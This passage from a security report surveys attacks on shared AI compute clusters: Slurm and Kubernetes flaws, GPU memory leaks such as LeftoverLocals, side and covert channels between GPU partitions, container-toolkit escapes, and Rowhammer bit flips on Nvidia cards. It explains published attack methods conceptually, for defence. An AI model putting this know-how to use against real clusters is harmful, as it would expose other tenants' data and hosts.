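Another memory error, CVE-2026-65108, could be worse than a crash. It is an overflow in slurmstepd, the helper that slurmd starts for each part of a job. Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* describes the overflow as controlled by the attacker while the helper is running as root. Flaws like this sometimes let an attacker run their own code as root, but neither Wickberg nor Debian reports that anyone has done so with this one.

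Slurm can run containers itself, and its code for cleaning up after them could follow a misleading link to the wrong files. An attacker could also use this to delete other people's files on the node, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-65109*. Sites that run containers with a separate tool such as Apptainer probably never used that code.

The remaining fixes mostly concern the accounting database. Slurm had built database queries from names it received without checking them for characters that change a query's meaning. It now rejects unsafe cluster names and non-numeric identifiers. Debian's entry for *CVE-2026-65139* mentions only unsafe queries, not their consequences, but the database can hold every user's limits and privileges, so being able to change it would be valuable to an attacker.

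In Slurm, operators manage users and jobs but rank below administrators. Debian's *CVE-2026-65140* describes a flaw that let an operator alter administrators' accounts through the database. Exploiting it did not require a malformed query.

The year before, Wickberg's *Slurm versions 24.11.5, 24.05.8, and 23.11.11 are now available* described a very similar mistake, CVE-2025-43904, which let a coordinator promote a user to administrator. Sekou Diakite of the computer maker HPE had reported it. A coordinator manages the members of one account and is often the head of a research group, so the coordinator may well be a professor who has never administered a computer. Given the thefts of university logins described above, someone else may also be able to use the professor's login. Giving fewer people the role limits the damage from similar mistakes, but a big university then has to handle every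 change of group membership centrally.

### Getting the fixes onto the machines

Upgrading Slurm fixes all of these flaws, but Linux distributions can take a long time to ship the fixes. Ubuntu's *USN-8236-1* (2026) fixed the coordinator flaw on 6 May 2026, a year after SchedMD did, and also fixed four Slurm flaws from 2023 in Ubuntu 22.04. In late November 2026, Debian still listed the Slurm package in release 12 as vulnerable to the file-copying flaw, although release 13 had the fix. An administrator who takes Slurm from one of these distributions can therefore be exposed for months, even when installing every update on the day it appears. Building Slurm directly from SchedMD's releases avoids the wait but takes more work.

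SchedMD supports each major version for only 18 months. Version 25.05, one of the three that received the September fixes, went out of support in November.

Customers who rent clusters may also have to act to get a patch. Google updated the default system images of its cluster service on 27 August, but according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026), customers had to recreate any node built before that date. Images with an older version of the Nvidia driver will not get the patch, so customers who kept that driver for stability must change it or stay vulnerable.

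Long jobs also delay some fixes. According to SchedMD's *Upgrade Guide*, administrators can replace Slurm's programs while jobs run, provided the interruption is shorter than the time limit after which the controller treats a node as down. But a job that has already started keeps the old version of the helper program slurmstepd until it ends. Three of September's eight CVEs concern slurmstepd, and those fixes only protect jobs that start after the upgrade. An attacker's new jobs get the corrected version, so most of the remaining risk probably comes from jobs the attacker already had running.

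The usual answer is to limit how long any job may run. If the limit is a day, no old helper keeps running for more than a day after the upgrade. Training runs tolerate this better than many other programs because they can continue from a checkpoint in a new job, but they lose the time spent restarting and may have to queue again on a busy machine. Runs lasting weeks are most common on clusters dedicated to one model, where the owners have little reason to impose such a limit.

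Administrators must also upgrade in a fixed order, starting with the accounting database, then the controller, then the nodes. A large database can be unavailable for tens of minutes while it converts its records. SchedMD does not support returning to the earlier version once the new programs have started. Administrators therefore have good reasons to test first, but a publicly known flaw remains unpatched while they do.

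### Abuse that needs no flaw

Much of what an attacker wants from a scheduler is available to any user by design. Slurm's open queue shows the names of other people's jobs and the nodes they run on. The node list is more useful to a malicious tenant, because attacks on shared hardware require running on the same machine as the victim. A competitor can also learn from job names and usage totals which projects are running and how large they are.

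Administrators can hide this with a setting called PrivateData, but it is easy to configure incompletely because Slurm reads it from both the controller's configuration and the database's. *Is there bug in PrivateData=jobs option of slurmdbd?*, a message from 2021, describes a site that had set it only for the controller, so users could still list everyone's jobs through the accounting records. When the site added the setting for the database, users could no longer see their own jobs there either. *PrivateData* (kmorimoto, 2025) reports that the setting hid other people's jobs in one command's output while another command still displayed everyone's usage. Administrators who turn it on should log in as an ordinary user and try every command that lists jobs or usage.

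The privatedata setting also adds load to the controller, which must work out which jobs a user is allowed to see each time that user asks for the queue. Hamel (2018) reported in *Mitigate excessive CPU usage during "squeue -u" with privatedata* that this overwhelmed the controller at a site with thousands of jobs, where a few users' badly written scripts requested the queue dozens of times a second. A malicious user could slow the whole cluster's scheduling in the same way, using only permitted commands.

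An even simpler attack is to hoard resources by submitting a great many jobs or by reserving GPUs and leaving them idle. Slurm can cap what each user, account or queue may take, and it can lower the priority of people who have recently used a lot. A related problem is that jobs on a shared node use the same temporary directories. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* points to a Slurm feature that gives each job its own.

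A cap on each account's resource use that was low enough to stop all hoarding would also block the large jobs the cluster exists to run. Because caps apply per account, an attacker with several stolen logins can use the allowance of each one.

Slurm does not by itself prevent users from logging in to a node that it has assigned to someone else. Such a user could look at the other person's processes and temporary files, or take processor time without queuing. SchedMD provides a login module that blocks logins by anyone without a job on the node, and a script can kill whatever a user has left running there when the job ends. Both are optional, and neither separates two users whose jobs share a node, since both are allowed on it. Giving every job whole nodes solves that, but wastes GPUs when jobs are small.

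### Kubernetes

Kubernetes, originally developed to keep web services running, runs containers in groups called pods. It usually separates tenants by namespace, a named section of the cluster with its own users and permissions. Every request, whether from a person or a program, goes through the API server, which checks who sent it and what their role allows. Users see only what their roles permit, which is a better starting point than Slurm's open queue.

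Programs in a Kubernetes cluster identify themselves with service accounts. By default, Kubernetes puts a token for one of these accounts in a file in each pod, and anyone who can run code in the pod can use it. If Ray runs on Kubernetes, an attacker who submits a job through an open Ray dashboard, as in the ShadowRay attacks, would therefore get the token as well as the GPUs. The default service account can do almost nothing, but administrators often give more powerful accounts to the tools that start and monitor training jobs. Turning off the token is a good defence for programs that don't need it, but it can't protect the tools that do.

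A user who can create pods in a Kubernetes namespace can generally run one under any service account in that namespace and so gain the account's rights. Unless a policy forbids it, the user can also request a privileged pod, which has almost the same power over the node as root. Kubernetes includes policies that forbid this, but does not enforce them until an administrator turns them on.

GPUs make strict policies harder to apply. A Kubernetes operator is a program that installs and maintains other software on the cluster, and is unrelated to Slurm's operators. Nvidia's GPU Operator installs the driver and related tools on every GPU node, and needs privileged pods to load a driver into the kernel. Administrators therefore have to exempt its namespace from the strict policies, which lets anyone who can create pods there take over the GPU nodes. The defence is to keep tenants out of that namespace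 entirely and monitor it for changes.

An attacker with root on a single node gets less from Kubernetes than from Slurm with MUNGE, at least in a well-configured cluster. Each node has its own credential, which the API server can restrict to the pods assigned to that node, so there is no shared key that would let the attacker impersonate anyone. The attacker still gets the tokens of all pods on the node. If one of them belongs to a tool with rights over the whole cluster, the result is much the same as a stolen MUNGE key. Administrators can reduce those rights or keep such tools on separate machines, but vendors often set the permissions in advance, and trimming them may stop the GPUs from working.

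The standard Kubernetes scheduler has traditionally placed pods one at a time, which suits web services but not training, where hundreds of pods have to start together. AI clusters therefore add another scheduler, such as Nvidia's KAI Scheduler, which must also keep tenants separate. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA KAI Scheduler* (2026) lists two medium-severity flaws from May. One let a user cross the boundary between tenants and tamper with data by referring to pods in another namespace. The other was a missing authentication check. Nvidia has patched both.

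Patching is no easier here for long training runs. Administrators can usually update the API server without disturbing running pods, but before installing a new kernel or GPU driver, they have to move all GPU work off the node. A web service is barely affected because its other copies keep answering requests, but a training job stops on every node until a replacement is ready.

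## How can one job reach another's data through the GPU and its software?

When a scheduler puts two tenants on the same GPU, the Linux accounts that keep their files apart do not separate their data on the chip. That separation depends on the GPU hardware, its driver, and the software that lets containers use the GPU.

### How programs share a GPU

Every program that uses an Nvidia GPU gets a context, which is roughly equivalent to a process on a CPU. Each context has a page table, a list that maps the addresses a program uses to places in physical memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUBreach* that the driver, which runs with full privileges on the host, writes the page tables, and a memory-management unit on the GPU uses them to translate every access. A program normally can't read another program's memory because its own page table has no entry pointing there. But the page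 tables are also stored in GPU memory, so a flipped bit in one of them can give a program access to another's memory.

The simplest way to share a GPU is to give each job the whole chip until it ends. Large training runs work this way. No other tenant is on the GPU at the same time, so the remaining risk is the data a job leaves behind.

When several programs share a GPU, Nvidia's default is time-slicing, in which the GPU runs one context for a short period, then switches to the next. Kim, Lim and colleagues, in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, measured a maximum time slice of about two milliseconds on three gaming cards. Page tables keep the programs' memory separate, but the programs share the same caches.

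Time-slicing wastes much of the chip when each program is small. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets small programs run simultaneously as clients of one server process. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, write that tenants who distrust each other must not share a GPU this way, because MPS neither isolates their address spaces nor contains errors. Newer GPUs do give each client its own address space, but a serious fault in one client can still stop the others.

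Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which Nvidia introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides the hardware. An administrator can split a GPU into up to four or seven instances, depending on the model. Each has its own compute units, memory channels and part of the L2 cache, the large cache that all compute units otherwise share. Programs in different instances run at the same time. Tenants in containers still share the host's driver, however.

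A virtual GPU (vGPU) is assigned to a virtual machine, which has its own operating system and GPU driver. A manager program on the host gives each virtual machine a fixed part of the GPU's memory, but the machines take turns using all the compute units. In 2023, Zhang, Allen and colleagues could not find a cloud provider that shared GPUs between customers this way. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) lists four that do: Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr. Nvidia lets administrators combine vGPU with MIG on some GPUs.

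| Sharing mode | What the hardware separates | What the driver or other software separates | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job after another | Nothing, as only one job runs | Old and new data, if something clears the memory | Anything the clearing misses |
| Time-slicing | Memory, by checking addresses | Memory, by writing the page tables | Caches, compute units (in turns), driver |
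| MPS | Memory, on newer GPUs | Little beyond the page tables | Caches, compute units, server process, serious faults |
| MIG | Compute units, L2 cache, memory channels | Page tables within each instance | Connection to the host, some small circuits, and the driver if tenants use containers |
| vGPU | Memory, by checking addresses | Memory shares, operating systems, guest drivers | Caches, compute units (in turns), manager program |

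### What the last job left behind

Memory keeps its contents until something overwrites them or the power goes off. When a program ends, the driver marks its memory as free, which does not erase the data. If neither the driver nor the GPU clears that memory before another program receives it, that program can read the old data.

Operating systems have long cleared ordinary memory before reusing it, but GPU makers designed their chips for graphics, where speed was critical and a leak rarely had serious consequences. Clearing memory takes time, which is a reason to skip it.

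The best-known recent case is LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), which the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found that some GPUs did not clear local memory, a small, fast store in each compute unit. The short routines that make up a GPU program can use it for data they need repeatedly. On the affected chips, a routine could read whatever the previous one had left there, even if that one belonged to another user or ran in another container.

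An attacker needed only permission to run ordinary GPU programs on the victim's machine. The attack program could be shorter than ten lines, and the victim had almost no way to notice it. Web pages apparently could not carry out the attack, because browsers add memory checks to the GPU code they run.

Sorensen and Khlaaf demonstrated the leak on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a gaming card, while another user chatted with a language model of 7 billion weights. Each run of the attacking routine captured about 5.5 MB, nearly all the local memory on the card. The captured data added up to 181 MB over one query to the model.

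To turn this data into text, the attacker first worked out which openly available model the victim was using, then watched for the input to its last layer. That input was small enough to fit in local memory, and the attacker could use the model's public weights to finish the calculation and recover most of the answer. A victim with a private model would be safer from this method, but fragments of the model's weights might leak instead.

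Nvidia and Arm confirmed that their devices were not affected. Intel did not reply, and Sorensen and Khlaaf saw no leak on the two Intel GPUs they tested. The other makers were at different stages on 1 February 2024:

| Maker | Status on 1 February 2024 |
|---|---|
| AMD | Devices still affected; the company was investigating mitigations |
| Apple | Fixes in the A17 and M3 processors; the M2 MacBook Air still appeared vulnerable |
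| Qualcomm | A firmware patch for some devices; others possibly still affected |
| Imagination | Some GPUs affected; a fix went to customers in December 2023 |

Programmers could also protect their own software by overwriting local memory at the end of every routine. This is difficult because much GPU code is hidden in libraries, and a compiler may remove the clearing instructions when nothing reads the result.

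The full attack has to run between the victim's routines, so both programs must be using the GPU during the same period. When each job has the GPU to itself, the next tenant could read only what the last routine left in local memory, about 5 MB on that card, and the GPU's much larger main memory is the bigger concern. Nvidia's chips can also leak data in principle, since earlier academic work found them leaking it between processes and even across virtual machines. This is why NIST has a rule on clearing accelerators between jobs.

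Clearing the memory may still leave traces of an earlier program. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, studied Nvidia's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. Its hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory. They found that these counts remain after a program ends and reset only when a new program starts on an otherwise idle GPU. A later program can in principle use the counts to work out how often an earlier one used that memory, though this reveals far less than the data itself.

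### Watching a neighbour through shared hardware

An attacker who uses a side channel measures how the victim's activity affects something both of them use, and infers the rest.

In the classic example, the attacker fills part of a cache with its own data, waits, and then times how long it takes to read that data again. If a read is slow, the victim has pushed the data out, and the attacker learns which part of the cache the victim used. The same method works on a translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent address translations so that the GPU doesn't have to look them up in the page table every time. Connections between GPUs leak information more simply, because traffic from one program delays traffic from another.

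*Beyond the Bridge* (2024) measured the delay caused by congestion on NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct link between GPUs in a machine. The same test on two linked GPUs took about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was quiet and 68,000 when it was congested. The spy and victim could be on different GPUs, so giving each tenant a whole GPU doesn't stop this attack. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) had already attacked the cache of one GPU from another.

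*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) showed that a spy program can identify other programs on the same system from their NVLink traffic. The spy recorded traffic on the links while 18 scientific and deep learning applications ran on an older Nvidia server and on a Google Cloud machine. A classifier then tried to name each application from the recordings. On two GPUs in Google's cloud, the classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure that counts both missed and false identifications, was nearly 97% using timing alone. Adding Nvidia's performance counters, which report traffic on the links, raised it to almost 98%. With eight GPUs, the score from timing alone fell to 73%.

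The leak also crosses between virtual machines. In one test, a spy in one virtual machine identified which of 50 cartoon characters another was drawing, with an F1 score of more than 88%, against 2% for guessing. This version of the attack needs the counters, which Nvidia lets administrators restrict. An attacker could get around the restriction by installing an older driver, since large cloud providers let customers choose the driver version in their own virtual machines.

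The researchers rented a four-GPU server and divided it into the two virtual machines themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the hardware can leak information between virtual machines, but not that Google would put two unrelated customers on GPUs that share a link. The GPUs were from generations launched in 2016 and 2017, and the team did not test the switched NVLink networks of newer servers.

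### Leaks between hardware partitions

Nvidia presents MIG as complete isolation, which should make it much harder to spy on, but Zhang, Allen and colleagues found that all instances in the A100 generation still used the same last-level TLB. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), which has an Nvidia co-author, takes this sharing as established and looks for ways to reduce the slowdown it causes.

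The 2023 attack used the buffer as a covert channel, which lets two cooperating programs communicate when they should be isolated from each other. One might be a malicious software package that a victim has installed in an instance without internet access, and the other a program the attacker runs in the neighbouring instance. On Puzl, a commercial cloud, the channel carried up to 31 kilobits per second with an accuracy of around 99.8%. At that speed, sending a private key would take a fraction of a second, but a 100 GB checkpoint would take almost ten months.

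Nvidia says it has mitigated the TLB channel in the next generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. But *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes another leak in Hopper GPUs. Launching a routine triggers memory barriers, commands that make the GPU finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. These barriers slightly delay some memory reads in other instances, although each instance has its own part of the cache. An attacker who keeps timing those reads can tell when the neighbour launches routines.

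The team recorded 20 language models on an H100, 300 times each, with varying prompts. Their classifier identified the model with an average F1 score of 94%. For one small model, they could also tell the exact number of tokens (word pieces) in an answer, between 30 and 100, 97.4% of the time. Input and output lengths can reveal the kind of task. Summarizing, for example, usually involves a long input and a short output.

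The length attack works only if the victim processes one request at a time. When a server handles a batch of requests, the attacker may see a set of answer lengths but can't match them to particular questions. Other busy instances also interfere, and two of them reduced the covert channel's capacity by up to half. On the older A100 and A30, launching a routine did not trigger the barriers, so the side-channel attack failed. A site that replaced its A100s to close the TLB leak would therefore have become vulnerable to this attack.

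The most recent attack on MIG, *PAGE404* of October 2026, uses the driver as well as the hardware. The GH200's driver moves data that the GPU uses often into the GPU's own memory. All instances depend on the same driver, so activity in one can delay a move in another. A spy program that timed the moves of its own data identified which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with up to 94% accuracy. It could also distinguish ordinary CPU benchmarks with up to 89% accuracy, though those victims didn't use the GPU at all.

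Classifiers trained in a laboratory often fail on a different machine, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested whether theirs would. They trained it on a GH200 at CloudLab, an academic test facility, and used it on another GH200 at the cloud provider Lambda, with a different driver version. It named the right model 72% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

Nvidia told the researchers that it did not consider the findings a security issue, because the leakage was coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink, which is a fair reply. Nvidia has a stronger point about coarseness, since the spy learns which model a neighbour runs and roughly how long its answers are, but does not obtain the weights or the text.

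That reply is still hard to reconcile with a product that Nvidia advertises as fully isolated. *Veiled Pathways* found other channels between instances in the way the GPU adjusts its memory speed and in the connection to the host. Partitioning the L2 cache and memory channels evidently leaves enough shared parts for researchers to keep finding new channels between instances.

### Leaks when programs take turns

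Kim and colleagues showed that a spy program can measure the length of a victim's turn under time-slicing, even though the two never run at the same moment. Their spy does almost nothing, but runs slightly longer than one turn allows. The GPU has to interrupt it, run the victim and then return to the spy, so the spy's total time from start to finish reveals how long the victim's turn was.

From the pattern in a series of these measurements, the spy identified which of 20 image-recognition models the victim was training. The average F1 score was 94%, even when the victim's images differed from those in the spy's practice data. With noise from other programs on the GPU, the average fell to 74%, and to 50% in the worst case.

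*SparLeak* (2026) describes an attack on GPUs without partitions that comes much closer to reading the victim's data than identifying the model does. It targets sparse attention, a shortcut that lets language models skip parts of a long text. The resulting pattern of memory accesses depends on the text, and the spy uses it to infer attributes of a user's question and recover tokens of the answer.

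Virtual machines don't remove the problem either. Jin and colleagues attacked the A10, a GPU that providers often use for virtual desktops. The TLB keeps its contents when the GPU switches from one virtual machine to another, so a spy can fill it during its own turn and check on its next turn which entries have disappeared. The team identified web pages on a victim's virtual desktop with up to 91% accuracy. In the video game Counter-Strike 2, they could detect opponents hidden from view. Nvidia concluded that this was not a bug, but said newer GPUs would separate the buffers better.

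### Can a spy get the right neighbour?

Nearly all these attacks assume the spy already shares hardware with the victim, and the researchers usually controlled both jobs. In practice, getting onto the same hardware is the hard part, because a cloud customer who rents a fraction of a GPU doesn't choose who gets the rest. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues did not attempt this step, but they cite other research in which attackers got onto the same Google Cloud hosts as their victims.

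An attack may be easier on a university cluster, because Slurm's open queue lists the nodes where other users' jobs run. The attacker still needs users to share GPUs, or at least nodes. Sharing a node may be enough, since *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a timing channel between separate GPUs that use the same host memory. A training run that occupies whole nodes leaves no room on them for an attacker's job.

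The attacker also has to record programs in advance, because the classifiers choose from a list of previously recorded programs. In the two MIG studies, these were mostly small language models. A victim's private model would not be on the list, but the attacker might still notice that it resembles a known one. That is useful for planning a further attack but not very useful alone.

Side channels matter most to customers who need to hide which model they run or how much they use it, and who rent part of a GPU from a provider that also serves their competitors. Covert channels are a more serious risk than their low speed suggests, because a site may rely on blocking a job's network access to keep passwords and keys from leaking, and a covert channel could pass them to another job that still has access.

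### Breaking out of the container

The software around the GPU has had more dangerous flaws. On many AI clusters, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives each container access to the host's GPUs when the container starts. CSCS's own software does much the same on Alps.

The toolkit runs as root on the host to do that, because it has to reach the host's files and change what the new container can access. An ordinary program inside a container must never be able to do either. The toolkit also has to handle a container image that may come from a stranger, and if there is a flaw in how it handles the image, the stranger may be able to gain the toolkit's privileges.

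CVE-2024-0132, which Nvidia fixed in September 2024, was a flaw of this kind. In its default configuration, the toolkit checked something in the container image and used it a moment later, and a specially prepared image could change it in between. The container could then gain access to the host's file system, which might expose other tenants' data and let the container take over the machine. Nvidia rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

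The fix was incomplete because a prepared image could still get around the check. Nvidia issued another CVE, CVE-2025-23359, and another update in February 2025. Administrators who had patched in September were therefore still exposed for several months, probably without knowing it.

In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a simpler way to escape a container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, which lets a malicious container gain full root access to the host with a three-line exploit. The flaw was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit's hooks, small programs that run while a container starts. One hook ran with high privileges but accepted settings from the container image.

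Nvidia's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering and information disclosure among the flaw's possible results. INCIBE gives the flaw a severity of 9.0. In an assessment included in MITRE's official record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported no known exploitation at the time but rated the technical impact as "total".

To exploit any of the three flaws, an attacker must start a container from their own image or persuade someone else to run it. This requirement hardly restricts attackers on clusters where users bring their own containers, as the Apertus team did on Alps, or on cloud services that run customers' models in containers. Someone who can only call a finished model over the internet usually can't choose the image.

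The damage depends on who else uses the host. On a shared Kubernetes node, the intruder could read every other container's files and access tokens. MIG would not help, because someone with root on the host controls the driver that sets up the partitions. On a Slurm cluster that uses MUNGE, the intruder could also take the shared key and use it to reach other nodes. A customer who rents a whole machine and already has root there gains much less.

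Updating the toolkit stops the known attacks. This is easier than replacing a GPU driver, because the toolkit runs when a container starts and administrators can usually upgrade it without stopping jobs. Apptainer avoids much of the danger because, by default, it adds the GPU libraries itself and runs without administrator rights. The more general defence is to run each tenant's containers in a separate virtual machine, so that escaping a container gives an attacker root only on a machine they already control.

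### Which sharing mode suits which tenants

Giving each job whole GPUs is right for large training runs, which use the full chip anyway. It also suits tenants who don't know each other, provided that the site clears the GPUs between jobs. Tenants who need to hide even their traffic patterns should get whole nodes, because NVLink can leak information between GPUs in the same machine. Small jobs, however, leave much of the hardware unused.

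Time-slicing suits one person's programs, or a class or research group whose members don't need to keep their data private from each other. MPS is best kept to a single user's jobs. It was designed to fill the GPU with small tasks, and one badly written program can crash the others.

MIG works well for colleagues who need predictable speed and for small models that answer a few requests at a time. It is also reasonable for strangers who can accept that a neighbour might learn which model they run and how heavily they use it. Strangers should have separate virtual machines rather than containers on a common host, so that a flaw in the container toolkit doesn't undo the hardware's separation. That isn't always possible, since Nvidia did not support vGPU on Arm-based systems such as the GH200 when Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested it.

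vGPU is the natural option for virtual desktops and other graphics work, which MIG does not generally support. It gives strangers their own operating systems and drivers, but not their own caches. Confidential computing adds protection against the provider, though Gu and colleagues could not test it together with MIG because Nvidia had not yet released the driver.

A provider can also reduce the risk by filling each GPU with jobs from a single customer. This keeps most of the savings from sharing, and an attacker has no other customer's jobs to observe on that GPU.

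## Can a GPU program change memory that does not belong to it?

On several of Nvidia's workstation cards, an ordinary GPU program can use Rowhammer, an attack on the memory chips themselves, to flip bits in memory that belongs to another user or to the driver. Researchers have used such flips to gain root on the host. Tests on two GPUs with HBM, the type of memory used in large training clusters, have so far produced no flips.

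### How hammering flips a bit

The main memory of a GPU is DRAM, like that of an ordinary computer. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in long rows. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row regularly. GDDR6, the memory on many gaming and workstation cards, does this every 32 milliseconds.

To read from a row, the chip first has to activate it, which copies the whole row into a buffer. Each activation makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak charge slightly faster. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip.

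Page tables can't prevent this, because the attacker reads only its own memory.

Bits in newer memory tend to flip after fewer activations because the cells are smaller and closer together. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, cite minimum counts of about 139,000 activations for DDR3 computer memory and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. On the GDDR6 cards they tested, the typical figure was around 11,000.

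Memory makers responded with targeted refresh, in which the chip tracks the rows that programs activate most often and refreshes their neighbours early. But the chip can track only a few rows, so attackers also activate many decoy rows, and the chip then refreshes the decoys' neighbours instead of the rows under attack.

The other usual defence is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so the hardware can repair small errors. On workstation cards with GDDR6, ECC is optional and usually off, because it takes up some memory and can slow programs down.

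### The first flips on a GPU

Researchers had used Rowhammer against ordinary computer memory for about ten years before anyone made it work on a separate graphics card. GPUs looked like harder targets because a memory access can take up to four times as long as on a CPU, GDDR6 refreshes more often than DDR4, and Nvidia does not publish how addresses map to memory rows.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) made up for slow memory accesses by running many threads at once. They found eight flipped bits in the four memory banks they tested on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, with ECC off. The same method produced no flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a server GPU.

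A single flip was enough to ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, part of which is an exponent that sets the number's size. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.1 becomes about 6,550. In the researchers' test, one such flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The other four models they tested also fell below 1%.

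The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim through time-slicing, and the victim's weights had to be stored exactly where a bit could flip. The researchers could arrange this because the driver allocates memory predictably. The attacker could damage the victim's model but could not read it or take over the machine.

### Corrupting the page tables

Three papers from the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy achieved much more with the same kind of bit flip. On CPUs, attackers have used Rowhammer to alter programs that run with administrator rights. A GPU runs no such programs, but it keeps its page tables in the same memory as its users' data.

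Most of each page-table entry is the number of a physical page, the block of memory that holds the program's data. Suppose an entry holds the number 1000. If one particular bit flips, the number becomes 1016, and the GPU will let the program read and write physical page 1016, even if it belongs to another program.

On its own, this gives the attacker access to one random page. The attacks therefore placed another part of the attacker's page table in that page. The program could then edit those entries to point anywhere, which gave it access to all of the GPU's memory.

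The driver normally keeps page tables well away from users' data, so that a program can't hammer the rows next to the tables. Each of the three teams found a way to make the driver put page tables next to memory the attacker controlled.

In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues used full access to an A6000's memory to recover secret keys from an Nvidia encryption library while another process was using it. Each key stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond, and they captured it in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They could also copy the weights of a language model while it was answering requests.

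They also changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, the Nvidia library that does much of the arithmetic for AI models. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their speed changed by less than 7%. A victim would have trouble finding the cause, because the weights are undamaged and users can't inspect the copy of the code on the GPU.

### From the GPU to the host

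Each page-table entry also records whether its address is in the GPU's memory or the host's, because GPUs routinely read and write host memory directly. An attacker who can edit the entries can therefore change this setting to reach host memory, where the kernel records which programs have root.

Hu and colleagues gained read and write access to all of the host's memory this way. Once they had found a usable flip on a card, the attack took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials. Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, corrupted the page directory, the upper level that lists the individual page tables, and also gained root on the host. They showed that cheaper cards are vulnerable too, with 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 gaming card against 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

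Both attacks work only if the host's IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) is off. The IOMMU limits each device, such as a GPU or network card, to the parts of the host's memory that the operating system has assigned to it. It is off by default on many machines, including many that run Ubuntu Linux.

GPUBreach got past the IOMMU. The GPU and its driver exchange messages through a few areas of host memory, which the IOMMU has to leave open to the GPU. Normally only protected parts of the GPU write to these areas, so the driver trusted their contents. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where it used these values without checking them. By tampering with one message, they made the driver overwrite kernel memory that the GPU could not reach directly, and gained root access.

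That route combines a hardware fault with programming mistakes in the driver. It also requires the attacker to already know, from another leak, where the kernel keeps certain data. Lin and colleagues reported the attack to Nvidia in November 2025 and later to the large cloud companies, and Google paid them a $600 reward.

The number of GPUs sharing a node makes little difference to this last step. A user who has a whole GPU to themselves can still become root on the host. On a Slurm cluster that uses MUNGE, root on one node can read the key that all the nodes share.

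### Why correcting errors was supposed to be enough

All the attacks up to this point needed ECC to be off. Nvidia confirmed the GPUHammer findings in 2025 and advised customers to turn on system-level ECC, which the GPU's memory controller handles. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, newer GPUs whose memory chips have built-in ECC use it automatically.

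Enabling ECC was good advice at the time, since every flip observed in GPUHammer was a single bit, which ECC repairs. But customers who rent their cards can't always follow it. GPUBreach (Lin et al.) found two cloud providers that offered A6000 or A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

The ECC on these GPUs corrects one wrong bit in a block of data and detects two. A very simple code with the same ability stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111:

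| Flips in a stored 0 | Memory now holds | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000, which is correct |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, because 0000 and 1111 are equally close |
| Three | 0111 | "Restores" 1111, which is wrong, and reports a successful repair |

With three flips, the damaged data looks like a 1 with a single error, so the hardware changes the last correct bit and passes on the wrong value without a warning.

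Practical codes need far fewer extra bits, but they have the same weakness. Nvidia does not disclose its error-correcting code, but GPUThor infers from observed errors that one extra byte protects each 16 bytes of data. This works well against natural faults, which rarely flip three bits in the same 16 bytes. Rowhammer concentrates its flips in the rows next to the ones it hammers, so with enough flips, two or three will sometimes land in the same 16 bytes.

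### GPUThor

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced enough of them. Earlier GPU attacks activated the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target, so most of the hammering was wasted. The strongest attacks on CPUs concentrate on the rows next to the target, but this had not worked on a GPU because its memory system merges repeated requests for the same row into one. *GPUThor* keeps the requests separate. Lin, Qu and colleagues also worked out when the memory chips perform targeted refreshes, and timed the hammering to avoid them.

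They tested four workstation cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which came out in 2020. With ECC off, they hammered four memory banks on each card for 24 hours per bank, and did the same with the GPUHammer method for comparison.

| Card | Flips with the GPUHammer method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per GB | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
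| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | about 73,000 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | about 75,000 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | about 378,000 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | about 114,000 | 53 | 0 |

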